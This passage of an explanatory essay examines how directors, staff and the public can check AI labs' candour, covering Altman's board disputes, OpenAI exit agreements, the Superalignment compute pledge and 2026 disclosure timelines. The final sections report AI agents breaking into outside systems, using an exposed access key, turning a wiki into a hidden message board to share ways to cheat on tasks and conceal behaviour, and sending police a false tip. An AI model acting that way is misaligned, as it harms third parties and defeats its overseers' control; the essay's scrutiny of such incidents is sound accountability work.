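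A missing notice to the board means little unless the company's files normally contain such notices. One trial exhibit, reproduced in Willison (2026), is an email Altman sent the board on 1 October 2022, about two months before the launch. It described a different plan, to release a language model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers. Altman promised to discuss the plan at the next board meeting and said he wanted to move soon, "before Stability or someone else does". So he did sometimes tell the directors about a release in advance and in writing, which counts against any claim that he routinely kept release plans from them. The email also makes it harder to argue that releases were not the board's business.

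The innocent explanation is a good one in this case. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become the best-known product in the industry within weeks. A board doesn't need notice of every demonstration. The headline of Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes the Twitter line, which is the most memorable of the six complaints but probably the weakest as evidence of deceit. Nobody says that Altman told the directors anything false about the launch, or that a pending board decision depended on it.

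### Who owned the Startup Fund

Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invests in young AI companies, although its name suggests that it belongs to OpenAI. In the interview that Transformer transcribed, Toner said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the fund, while repeatedly presenting himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company". The other directors were surprised to find out, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, partly because the arrangement meant that OpenAI's investors would receive none of the fund's profits.

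Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, he also said that his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. In both answers he accepts that he owned the fund, so the disagreement is about whether that mattered.

Documents could resolve most of the remaining questions. A fund's legal agreements state who may take the profits, choose the investments and transfer ownership, and tax advice from the time would show whether the tax explanation was the original reason or came later. The exact wording of what he told directors also matters. If he has no shares in OpenAI, he can truthfully say so. But if he says he has no financial interest in the company while legally owning a fund that bears its name, his listeners will probably form a false belief, which would make the statement a misleading half-truth even if he never took money from the fund.

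Directors need to know about such holdings to judge whether a deal is good for the company or for the person proposing it. Zilis gave an example from the same board. OpenAI considered an agreement with Helion, a nuclear energy company with no product on the market, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She thought the idea came "super out of left field". She could raise that objection because she knew both men stood to gain.

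### What McCauley had or hadn't said

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that was more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner said in the same interview that he then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said this. Hagey called Altman's claim the most egregious of the lies, and thezvi thinks it was enough by itself to justify dismissing him.

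The company's files would not answer this question, but two directors could settle it in a short phone call, because McCauley knows what she said to Altman and Sutskever knows what Altman said to him. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave, though he didn't remember the specifics. He also said he had thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had supported her removal at least at one point.

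That testimony suggests that wanting Toner gone was not in itself a sign of bad faith on Altman's part, since a colleague who later voted against him shared his view of the paper. It does not settle whether he told the alleged falsehood about McCauley. He might have taken some mild criticism by McCauley as agreement that Toner should go, and passed it on with too much confidence. By Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal when they compared their recollections, so they may have been less inclined to interpret any ambiguity in his favour.

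If the report was false, though, it did more damage than an ordinary lie about a colleague. A director who hears that another director already wants someone out is more likely to agree, so a few such conversations can create a majority for removal where none existed.

### What an officer must tell the board

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. In Delaware, a chief executive's duty to inform the directors comes mainly from court decisions, and no statute lists what the chief executive must tell them. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the state's supreme court held that officers owe a corporation the same duties of care and loyalty as its directors. Officers are also agents, people who act on someone else's behalf, and an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal needs. The duty covers only material facts, meaning those relevant and important enough to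 matter to directors in making a decision.

Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report, which makes the officers' candour more important. Most directors take the chief executive's word, and the law normally allows them to.

Two later cases show how the duty works. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), a chief executive negotiated a merger without telling his board that he had discussed a much larger pay package at the combined company. The supreme court let the claim against him proceed because a reasonable director would have wanted to know. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower court, the Court of Chancery, ruled that officers must report warning signs to their superiors or the board. Anyone suing an officer for failing to do so must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

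The Startup Fund most resembles *Haley*, since both concern a personal interest that directors hadn't heard about, and a court would want to know what interest the fund's papers gave Altman. The McDonald's ruling bears on India, because a breach of a safety procedure is a warning sign if Altman knew of it. A case about the three approvals would depend on his state of mind, and one about the launch of ChatGPT would be difficult to build. Murati's complaint fits least well, because the duty is owed to the corporation and its board, and Altman was talking to a subordinate.

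Musk's lawsuit did not test any of this. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. In practice, only the board and the state's attorney general can enforce an officer's duty to a charity's board.

David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified about what well-run nonprofits customarily do. He had run one with more than a thousand employees for three years. He had never given expert evidence before, and he estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.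 He said that failing to keep the board fully informed was also unacceptable.

Murati testified that the model was reviewed, which contradicts the first half of Molo's assumption. Schizer's reasoning still applies to the second half. If a board overlooks false statements about safety reviews whenever the model turns out to be harmless, it will find out too late when a model is harmful.

### Where the checking breaks down

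Altman mostly briefed the directors orally. After the "many hours of briefing" reported by The New Yorker, McCauley could remember what he had covered but had no list to compare her memory with. A director can partly make up for the missing record by sending an email the same evening that begins "My understanding from today is". This gives the chief executive a chance to correct her and leaves a contemporaneous record if he doesn't. Doing this to a colleague is slightly hostile, which is presumably why few directors do it before they become suspicious.

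Formal minutes don't always settle what happened at a board meeting. When OpenAI was creating its for-profit structure, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. He voted against it, according to notes made at the time and described by The New Yorker in a passage that thezvi quotes, but the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI gave the magazine the minutes and said that several employees remembered him abstaining. The magazine reported that his recorded vote was apparently changed without his consent, after a lawyer warned that a dissent might invite investigation. Readers may doubt either account, since OpenAI wrote the minutes and Karnofsky is the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic.

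Directors also have to know what to ask for. Toner could ask for the approvals because Altman had named a panel and a number. To discover the release in India by asking, McCauley would have had to think to ask whether Microsoft had launched anything there that the safety panel hadn't seen. An executive who makes specific claims is therefore easier to catch than one who says little, especially if the board checks only what it has been told.

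The directors mostly skipped the last step in the autumn of 2023. Sutskever did not send Altman his memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his conduct, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, for fear that Altman would undermine the board before it could act. They may have been right about him, but they dismissed him without letting him answer the memo item by item, and it has been harder ever since to tell which items he could have explained. After the dismissal they pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and people on the call told The New Yorker that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying it. Even if he did, he was responding to a general accusation within days of losing his job, and his reply doesn't settle any of the six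 episodes.

A dispute from Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI shows how a document can be used to check a denial. According to The New Yorker, Amodei discovered that the company's deal with Microsoft contained a clause letting Microsoft block mergers, which he thought betrayed OpenAI's charter. Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then had another colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this, but anyone with access to the contract can check whether the clause was there.

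The hardest problem was that Altman, according to Toner, "could always come up with some kind of innocuous sounding explanation" for any individual case. The New Yorker similarly judged that the notes Sutskever and Amodei had compiled contained no single conclusive piece of evidence, and that each item alone might be met "with a shrug". The directors responded by considering the items together. If a sympathetic reader gave each of the six episodes an even chance of being innocent, and the episodes were independent, the chance that all six were innocent would be 1 in 64, or less than 2%.

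The six incidents aren't independent, however. A disorganised chief executive, or one who hears "probably fine" as "yes", could have caused several of them without meaning to deceive anyone. All six did work in Altman's favour, by removing an obstacle, sparing him a question or weakening a critic, as one would expect of deliberate deception. But the people who collected them were looking for grievances, and would hardly have written down the times he forgot to tell the board something that made him look good. Together, the incidents support the directors' conclusion that they could no longer rely on what he told them. They give weaker support to the claim that he lied every time, which the directors didn't need to prove to replace him.

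Toner said the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes before the two executives came forward in October 2023. The simplest would have been for the deployment safety board to report its approvals, any breaches and a monthly list of planned releases directly to the directors instead of through the chief executive. The directors would then have known about the three enhancements, the test in India and probably ChatGPT without having to judge anyone's honesty. These reports would not have helped them check what was said in a private conversation between Altman and Sutskever.

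## Finding secrecy and conflicting messages aimed at staff

Unlike directors, most employees can't ask for the document behind a statement, so they have to work from the contracts they sign, the promises the company makes them, and what their colleagues say they heard.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the spring of 2024 and said very little about why. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported one reason for their silence in Vox, in a passage Willison quotes. OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

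Non-disparagement agreements are common, but AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes threats to take back earned shares as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. The clause requiring leavers to keep the agreement secret probably did the most damage to candour inside OpenAI. Someone who says "I'm not allowed to comment" at least tells former colleagues that a restriction exists. OpenAI's leavers could not say even that, so current employees could not learn from them what they would face when they left.

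Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Business Insider. The wording had been standard since 2019. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained the documents, and the signatures on them made both men's statements harder to accept. Kwon and a vice-president had signed a letter, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, telling departing employees that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their shares. It is hard to believe that Kwon, a lawyer, overlooked such a plain sentence in a letter he had signed.

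Gizmodo reported that the documents suggest Altman knew too, but the evidence against him is weaker. According to Vox, his signature was on the 2023 incorporation documents that gave the company holding employees' shares broad powers to take those shares back. Chief executives sign many long legal documents without reading them closely, so the signature proves only that he had the chance to know. Emails in which lawyers explained the clause to him, if any exist, would be much better evidence.

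Kwon said his team knew about the problem for roughly a month before the public did. A month isn't long to redraft a contract, so the delay matters less than whether OpenAI told employees who left during that month about the problem. Business Insider also reported that some departing employees had seven days to sign, and that OpenAI resisted when at least two of them asked for more time. Whoever handled those requests knew the terms, whether or not Altman did.

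OpenAI then emailed former employees to release them, but outsiders could not tell who was still bound, because people who were bound could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, proposed that former employees who were free say so publicly, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions about the rest. One person's silence is weak evidence, because that person may never have seen the post. The absence of nearly everyone from one team would be stronger evidence.

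Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that at the end of July 2024 OpenAI promised five US senators it would not enforce non-disparagement terms against current or former staff, except where the agreement was mutual. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and they usually know the most, so the exception matters even though it sounds fair because the company has also promised to keep quiet about the leaver. The senators had also asked about a subtler penalty, excluding critics from the occasional sales where employees can sell their shares. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, but didn't address whether critics could be excluded from the sales.

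### Exit terms at Anthropic and other labs

Anthropic had concealed agreements too. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged in an online discussion in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested shares, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that everyone who had signed was now free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this.

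Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, published his agreement with the company in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. It explicitly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Critics called McCandlish's remark a lie, and *What could be more topical on the EAF* repeated the charge. McCandlish replied that he wasn't claiming Anthropic had never used confidential agreements. A former employee who contradicted him thought he might not have known about theirs. Altman also said he hadn't known, and anyone who accepts that defence for one of them on this evidence should be ready to accept it for the other.

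But Anthropic's terms were much milder. Nanda received a cash payment for signing, had no shares at stake and could have declined. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The clause also bound the company, and it left him free to report crimes and regulatory breaches and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law. When he asked to be released, Anthropic agreed. Apart from the secrecy, this is close to an ordinary severance deal, in which a company pays a departing employee extra partly for discretion.

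An employee reading an exit agreement should check what she forfeits by refusing to sign, whether she may tell others about the agreement, whether it exempts reports to the authorities, and how long she has to find a lawyer. OpenAI's exit papers were poor on forfeiture, secrecy and time. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that the papers also discouraged reports to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected such reports.

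Labs rarely publish their exit agreements, so anyone checking the terms today depends on leavers who are willing to show theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least made public promises that a leaver can compare with the draft in front of her. The evidence about other labs is patchier:

- **Meta** has enforced a non-disparagement term. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir, because of her 2017 severance agreement. Meta called the book false and defamatory.
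- **Google DeepMind** has barred some British researchers from joining competitors for up to a year, on pay, according to press reports in 2025. That limits where they work, and says nothing about whether they may criticise the company.
- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, told an engineer to delete a post ranking its Grok 3 model below some of OpenAI's or lose his job, by his own account in February 2025. He resigned.

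These cases don't establish what a researcher leaving any of the three companies signs now. A journalist could start by asking each company whether all its former employees are free to say if they have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

### The pledge of 20%

A promise that includes a number is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is computing power). The announcement also advertised jobs. Leike later told The New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool", in a passage quoted by thezvi.

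Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never came close to getting 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money. The two groups of sources may overlap, so their accounts may not be independent.

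How far 1–2% falls short depends on what the 20% was a share of. As an invented example, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total computing power then doubled annually, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in the first year | Units owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all computing power, including later purchases | 20 | 300 |
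| 20% of the July 2023 chips in every year | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of one year's work by the July 2023 chips, spread over four years | 5 | 20 |
| *What the team reportedly got: 1–2% of all computing power* | *1–2* | *15–30, had it continued* |

In the first year the team would have received between a twentieth and two-fifths of what it was due, so it was short on all three readings. If the company had kept giving the team 1–2% while it grew, the total over four years would have roughly met the narrowest version of the pledge. The wording supports that version, since "secured to date" excludes later purchases. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could say that it has until July 2027 to deliver.

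Outsiders mostly heard a bigger promise. The senators' letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", with no date attached. Leike was more careful on a podcast the month the promise was made, saying 20% of the compute "secured so far" (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

OpenAI told the senators that it was keeping the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

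Altman's version differs somewhat from what OpenAI had said. OpenAI did write in 2023 that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so the Superalignment team never had an exclusive claim. But the compute was for controlling superintelligence, and the announcement described making ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work. Altman's version makes the promise easier to keep by counting more kinds of work towards the 20%. It also makes the promise much larger, because it no longer limits the 20% to compute "secured to date". These changes make it hard to tell what OpenAI thinks it promised.

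Executives may have broken the promise innocently, because chips were scarce, ChatGPT was growing quickly, and they had promised more than they could spare. A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If executives already believed that in July 2023, they misled every researcher who joined or stayed because of the pledge. If they realised it later, they had been too optimistic, but they should then have told the team.

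Emails from the week of the announcement would help show which it was, and OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would show how much alignment work outside the team received. According to thezvi, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" says alignment is now one of the company's largest and most compute-rich research programmes. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of what happened in 2023.

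### Comparing notes

Murati helped to decide how much compute the Superalignment team got, Kahn's sources said, but she also had complaints about how Altman treated her. Reporters published two versions of her best-known sentence from the trial. Khaleej Times quotes her as saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", while Slashdot has "a completely different thing". The official transcript can settle which she said. The difference matters because two opposite statements can't both be true, but a chief executive can tell two people different things without misleading either.

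Murati also testified that Altman set executives against one another and behaved the same way after he returned in November 2023, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Sutskever made a similar complaint. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, Dupré reported.

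Employees can catch conflicting messages by comparing notes. Each should write down what they heard and when before hearing a colleague's version, because people easily adjust a vague memory to fit someone else's. They should then ask whether both statements could be true and whether anything changed between the two dates. If the statements still conflict, the employees can raise this with the speaker, preferably together and in writing.

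Murati was able to check the legal advice with Kwon because Altman had cited the lawyers. Kwon answered that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*. The lower-case "sam" suggests that Kwon typed this in a message. If so, a written record of his side exists from the time, which is stronger evidence than Murati's memory of a conversation.

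Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela worked at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic. According to The New Yorker, Altman summoned them and said he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said anything. Altman then denied having made the claim. He recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". Although the Amodeis checked the claim right away, the account still depends on what each person remembers of a spoken remark. Dario Amodei's notes help somewhat, though he now runs a rival company.

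Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams were "looped in" on a plan to raise trillions of dollars for making chips. Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved it. Because Leike objected in writing, an investigator can look up the message and its date.

Some contradictions are harmless, because managers think aloud and listeners tend to remember the part they liked. The New Yorker's list of alleged deceptions includes Altman offering the same job to two people. Without his exact words, it's impossible to tell whether he promised the job to both or only sounded them out, which is normal.

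Staff also have to talk to each other to compare notes. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that tech companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, read this as a comment on OpenAI, though Krueger was writing about tech companies in general. If a manager keeps asking staff to hide ordinary decisions from one another, the staff should write that down too.

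### Measuring a culture

Two colleagues who compare what they were told can expose an executive who misleads staff, but finding out whether the habit has spread requires asking many employees anonymously.

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), by the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, used surveys of this kind, in which employees of US companies said how far they agreed that management's actions matched its words and that management was honest and ethical. Companies whose staff agreed more strongly tended to have a higher market value relative to their assets. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in that ratio. The values that companies advertised on their websites made no apparent difference.

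The effect is modest, and causation may partly run the other way, since people think better of their bosses when the company is doing well. A more basic problem with using such surveys to look for deception is that successfully deceived employees will say their managers are honest.

For *Toxic Culture Is Driving the Great Resignation* (2022), Donald Sull, Charles Sull and Ben Zweig analysed 34 million online worker profiles and more than 1.4 million anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor. They found that a toxic culture was about ten times as powerful as pay in predicting how many people left a company in mid-2021 relative to others in its industry. However, their definition of "toxic" included disrespect and exclusion as well as unethical behaviour, so a high number of departures does not specifically indicate lying.

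Reviews of OpenAI from before May 2024 are also flawed because many of the people with most to criticise had signed agreements not to criticise it. Departures are easier to count but also easy to misread. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who had left in recent months, besides Leike and Sutskever. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". His reason is informative, but the total of eight means little unless we know how many stayed. If OpenAI had 80 safety researchers and lost eight in six months, it was losing about 20% a year, which would be normal in the technology industry. If it had 20, it lost 40% of them in half a year. Goldman reported that many dozens remained.

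A lab's directors could get better evidence by having an outside firm ask every team the same two questions about management twice a year and report the answers directly to them. They could then see whether trust collapsed in one team or everywhere, and whether it recovered when a manager left. The survey wouldn't work for very small teams, where people could guess who gave which answer. The letter that 747 OpenAI employees signed in 2023 can't replace such a survey, because they signed it publicly, in a crisis, with their colleagues watching.

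### Telling need-to-know rules from concealment

Labs have good reasons to keep some things from their own staff. A thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and an engineer can take a training method to a competitor just by remembering it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only people admitted to a project could discuss it, even in the office. Other employees will hear partial and sometimes contradictory accounts of the project, even when no one is deceiving them.

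An honest secrecy rule restricts information according to what a thief or competitor could do with it. In the invented lab, managers can properly keep the prompts that produced the break-in plan from almost everyone. But the rule doesn't justify hiding the bare result, one failure in eight tests, from a safety engineer who has to approve the release, because a competitor would gain little from it and she can't do her job without it.

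She can also ask when the company wrote the rule, since one that appeared the day after the failed test deserves suspicion. She should also ask who can see everything, because somebody outside the team that built the model, such as a security officer or a director, should be able to check that managers aren't using the rule to bury bad news. The rule never requires a manager to say that all the tests went well, since he can say "I can't discuss that" instead.

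OpenAI's exit agreement is hard to defend as a need-to-know rule. Ordinary confidentiality terms already protected the company's trade secrets, and learning that former employees weren't allowed to criticise OpenAI would not have helped a competitor build a better model.

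## Establishing when a company knew of a safety incident and whom it told

Employees can compare notes about a contract or a promise, but when a lab's AI agents break into someone else's computers, the victims are outside the company and often depend on the lab to tell them. This happened at several companies in 2026, so readers can compare how quickly each one disclosed the break-ins.

### The dates to collect

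For each incident, an investigator needs to find out:

1. when it happened
2. when the company detected it
3. when the company told those affected
4. when it told regulators
5. when the public learned of it
6. who revealed it

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the delay before detection is evidence about its monitoring, while the delay between detection and notice is evidence about its candour. Suppose a lab's agent breaks into a clinic's booking system on 1 March. If the lab finds out on 1 May and phones the clinic the next day, it has poor monitoring but has been candid. If it finds out on 2 March and phones on 2 May, the clinic has waited just as long, but the lab has to explain why it said nothing for two months.

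It matters who revealed the incident because a company that discloses it after a journalist calls has not shown that it would have done so without the call.

"The company knew" can mean several things. An automatic alert may go off on Monday, an analyst may read it on Wednesday, and an executive may hear about it a month later. An investigator should record who knew about the incident and how much each person knew.

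The table gives the main incidents of 2026. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Happened | Company detected it | Told those affected | Told regulators | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, looking for test answers | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | — | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents turn a German-language wiki into a message board | From May | "Weeks" before 4 September | — | — | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
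| An OpenAI agent gets into non-public files on an Australian Medicare site | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, by the affected agency | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| OpenAI agents behave unexpectedly on two US government agencies' websites | — | — | — | — | Late September, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into real systems in four incidents during security tests | — | — | — | — | 30 July to 9 September, from Anthropic |
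| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | — | About two months later | — | October, from Anthropic |
| A Meta model hacks another company during testing | — | — | — | — | August; Meta confirmed it |
| Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems during testing | — | — | — | — | September; Google confirmed it |

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

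OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened at Hugging Face. The alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the intrusion, so most of those ten days are the time OpenAI took to notice it.

The date of detection is debatable, though. In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three earlier signals:

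- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **5 July:** A second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made changes and resumed its security tests two days later.

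The break-in began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first signal. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. These dates are mostly grounds for criticising its monitoring and its decision to carry on testing, rather than its disclosure, because it could not have warned Hugging Face in June about an attack that hadn't happened yet.

According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. To check, an investigator would ask who received the May observation and the June alert, and whether either reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests.

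There is good evidence that OpenAI's security staff did not know in mid-July what their agents had done. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, possibly because of a time zone difference. Asking would have been a pointless risk for a company hiding its own attack, though the question could have been a bluff.

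The first public notice is harder to judge. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the notice omitted the three earlier signals, so readers would naturally assume there had been none. If its writers had already connected those signals to the break-in, the notice was a misleading half-truth. In the company's favour, the writers called their findings preliminary, and OpenAI itself published the earlier signals about five weeks later, in the report that prompted Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

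### The Medicare email

The Australian case has the best records, because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

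OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency, a total of 83 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84, apparently because it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. The one-day difference doesn't matter here, but it could where a law gives a company only 24 hours to report an incident.

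OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email did say that an OpenAI model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, so the agency had the main facts. But the choice of inbox made the email easy to mistake for a routine tip from a stranger, when OpenAI's own agent had carried out the intrusion.

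The government caused some of the later delay. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The two weeks between the email and the public announcement therefore shouldn't count against OpenAI.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

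### The wiki and the batch of six

Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the German-language wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. The Reuters report, which The Indian Express ran as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four people said legal advisers and others had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

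The researchers noticed that visitors from OpenAI had come to the wiki repeatedly after the episode. The wiki's server logs, which OpenAI doesn't control, should show when the first of them arrived. That date could help establish when OpenAI knew of the episode without relying on unnamed sources. A visit in early August would support the claim that officials knew for weeks.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the Reuters report. In a statement quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, it said its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web argues that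 OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld specific instances.

The resemblance is a fair reason for not issuing a press release, but a poor one for not telling the wiki's owners, whose moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June. The owners had the strongest claim to the information, and OpenAI failed them if it knew and didn't tell them.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaving models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when they were discovered. By those dates, OpenAI took 38 days to publish a case found on 9 August, 69 days for one found on 9 July and 114 days for those found on 25 May. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and said it had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). This explanation is believable, and the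 wait probably did little harm in most of the six cases. But in one case a model had used somebody's exposed access key without permission, and the owner of a key needs to hear about that straight away.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, promised faster reports. The company aims to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party. The Medicare break-in would probably have been one of these.

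OpenAI has sometimes been much quicker. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models had gone out of bounds during tests by outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had told OpenAI about one the day before, and the testing firm Irregular had told it about the other on 29 July. But the institute was publishing its own account, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident quiet for long. OpenAI's speed would fit a company that discloses promptly when others have done the investigating, but also one that discloses only what is about to come out anyway.

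Incidents that only the company knew about are a better test of candour. The unexpected behaviour of OpenAI's agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau may be an example. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI disclosed this behaviour after an internal review. It did so in the same week that Australia announced the Medicare breach, when it was already under pressure to reveal anything else it had found.

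### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's rivals have had similar accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models, which had been told they were in a simulation, broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did, but that finding does not show how promptly Anthropic told the victims.

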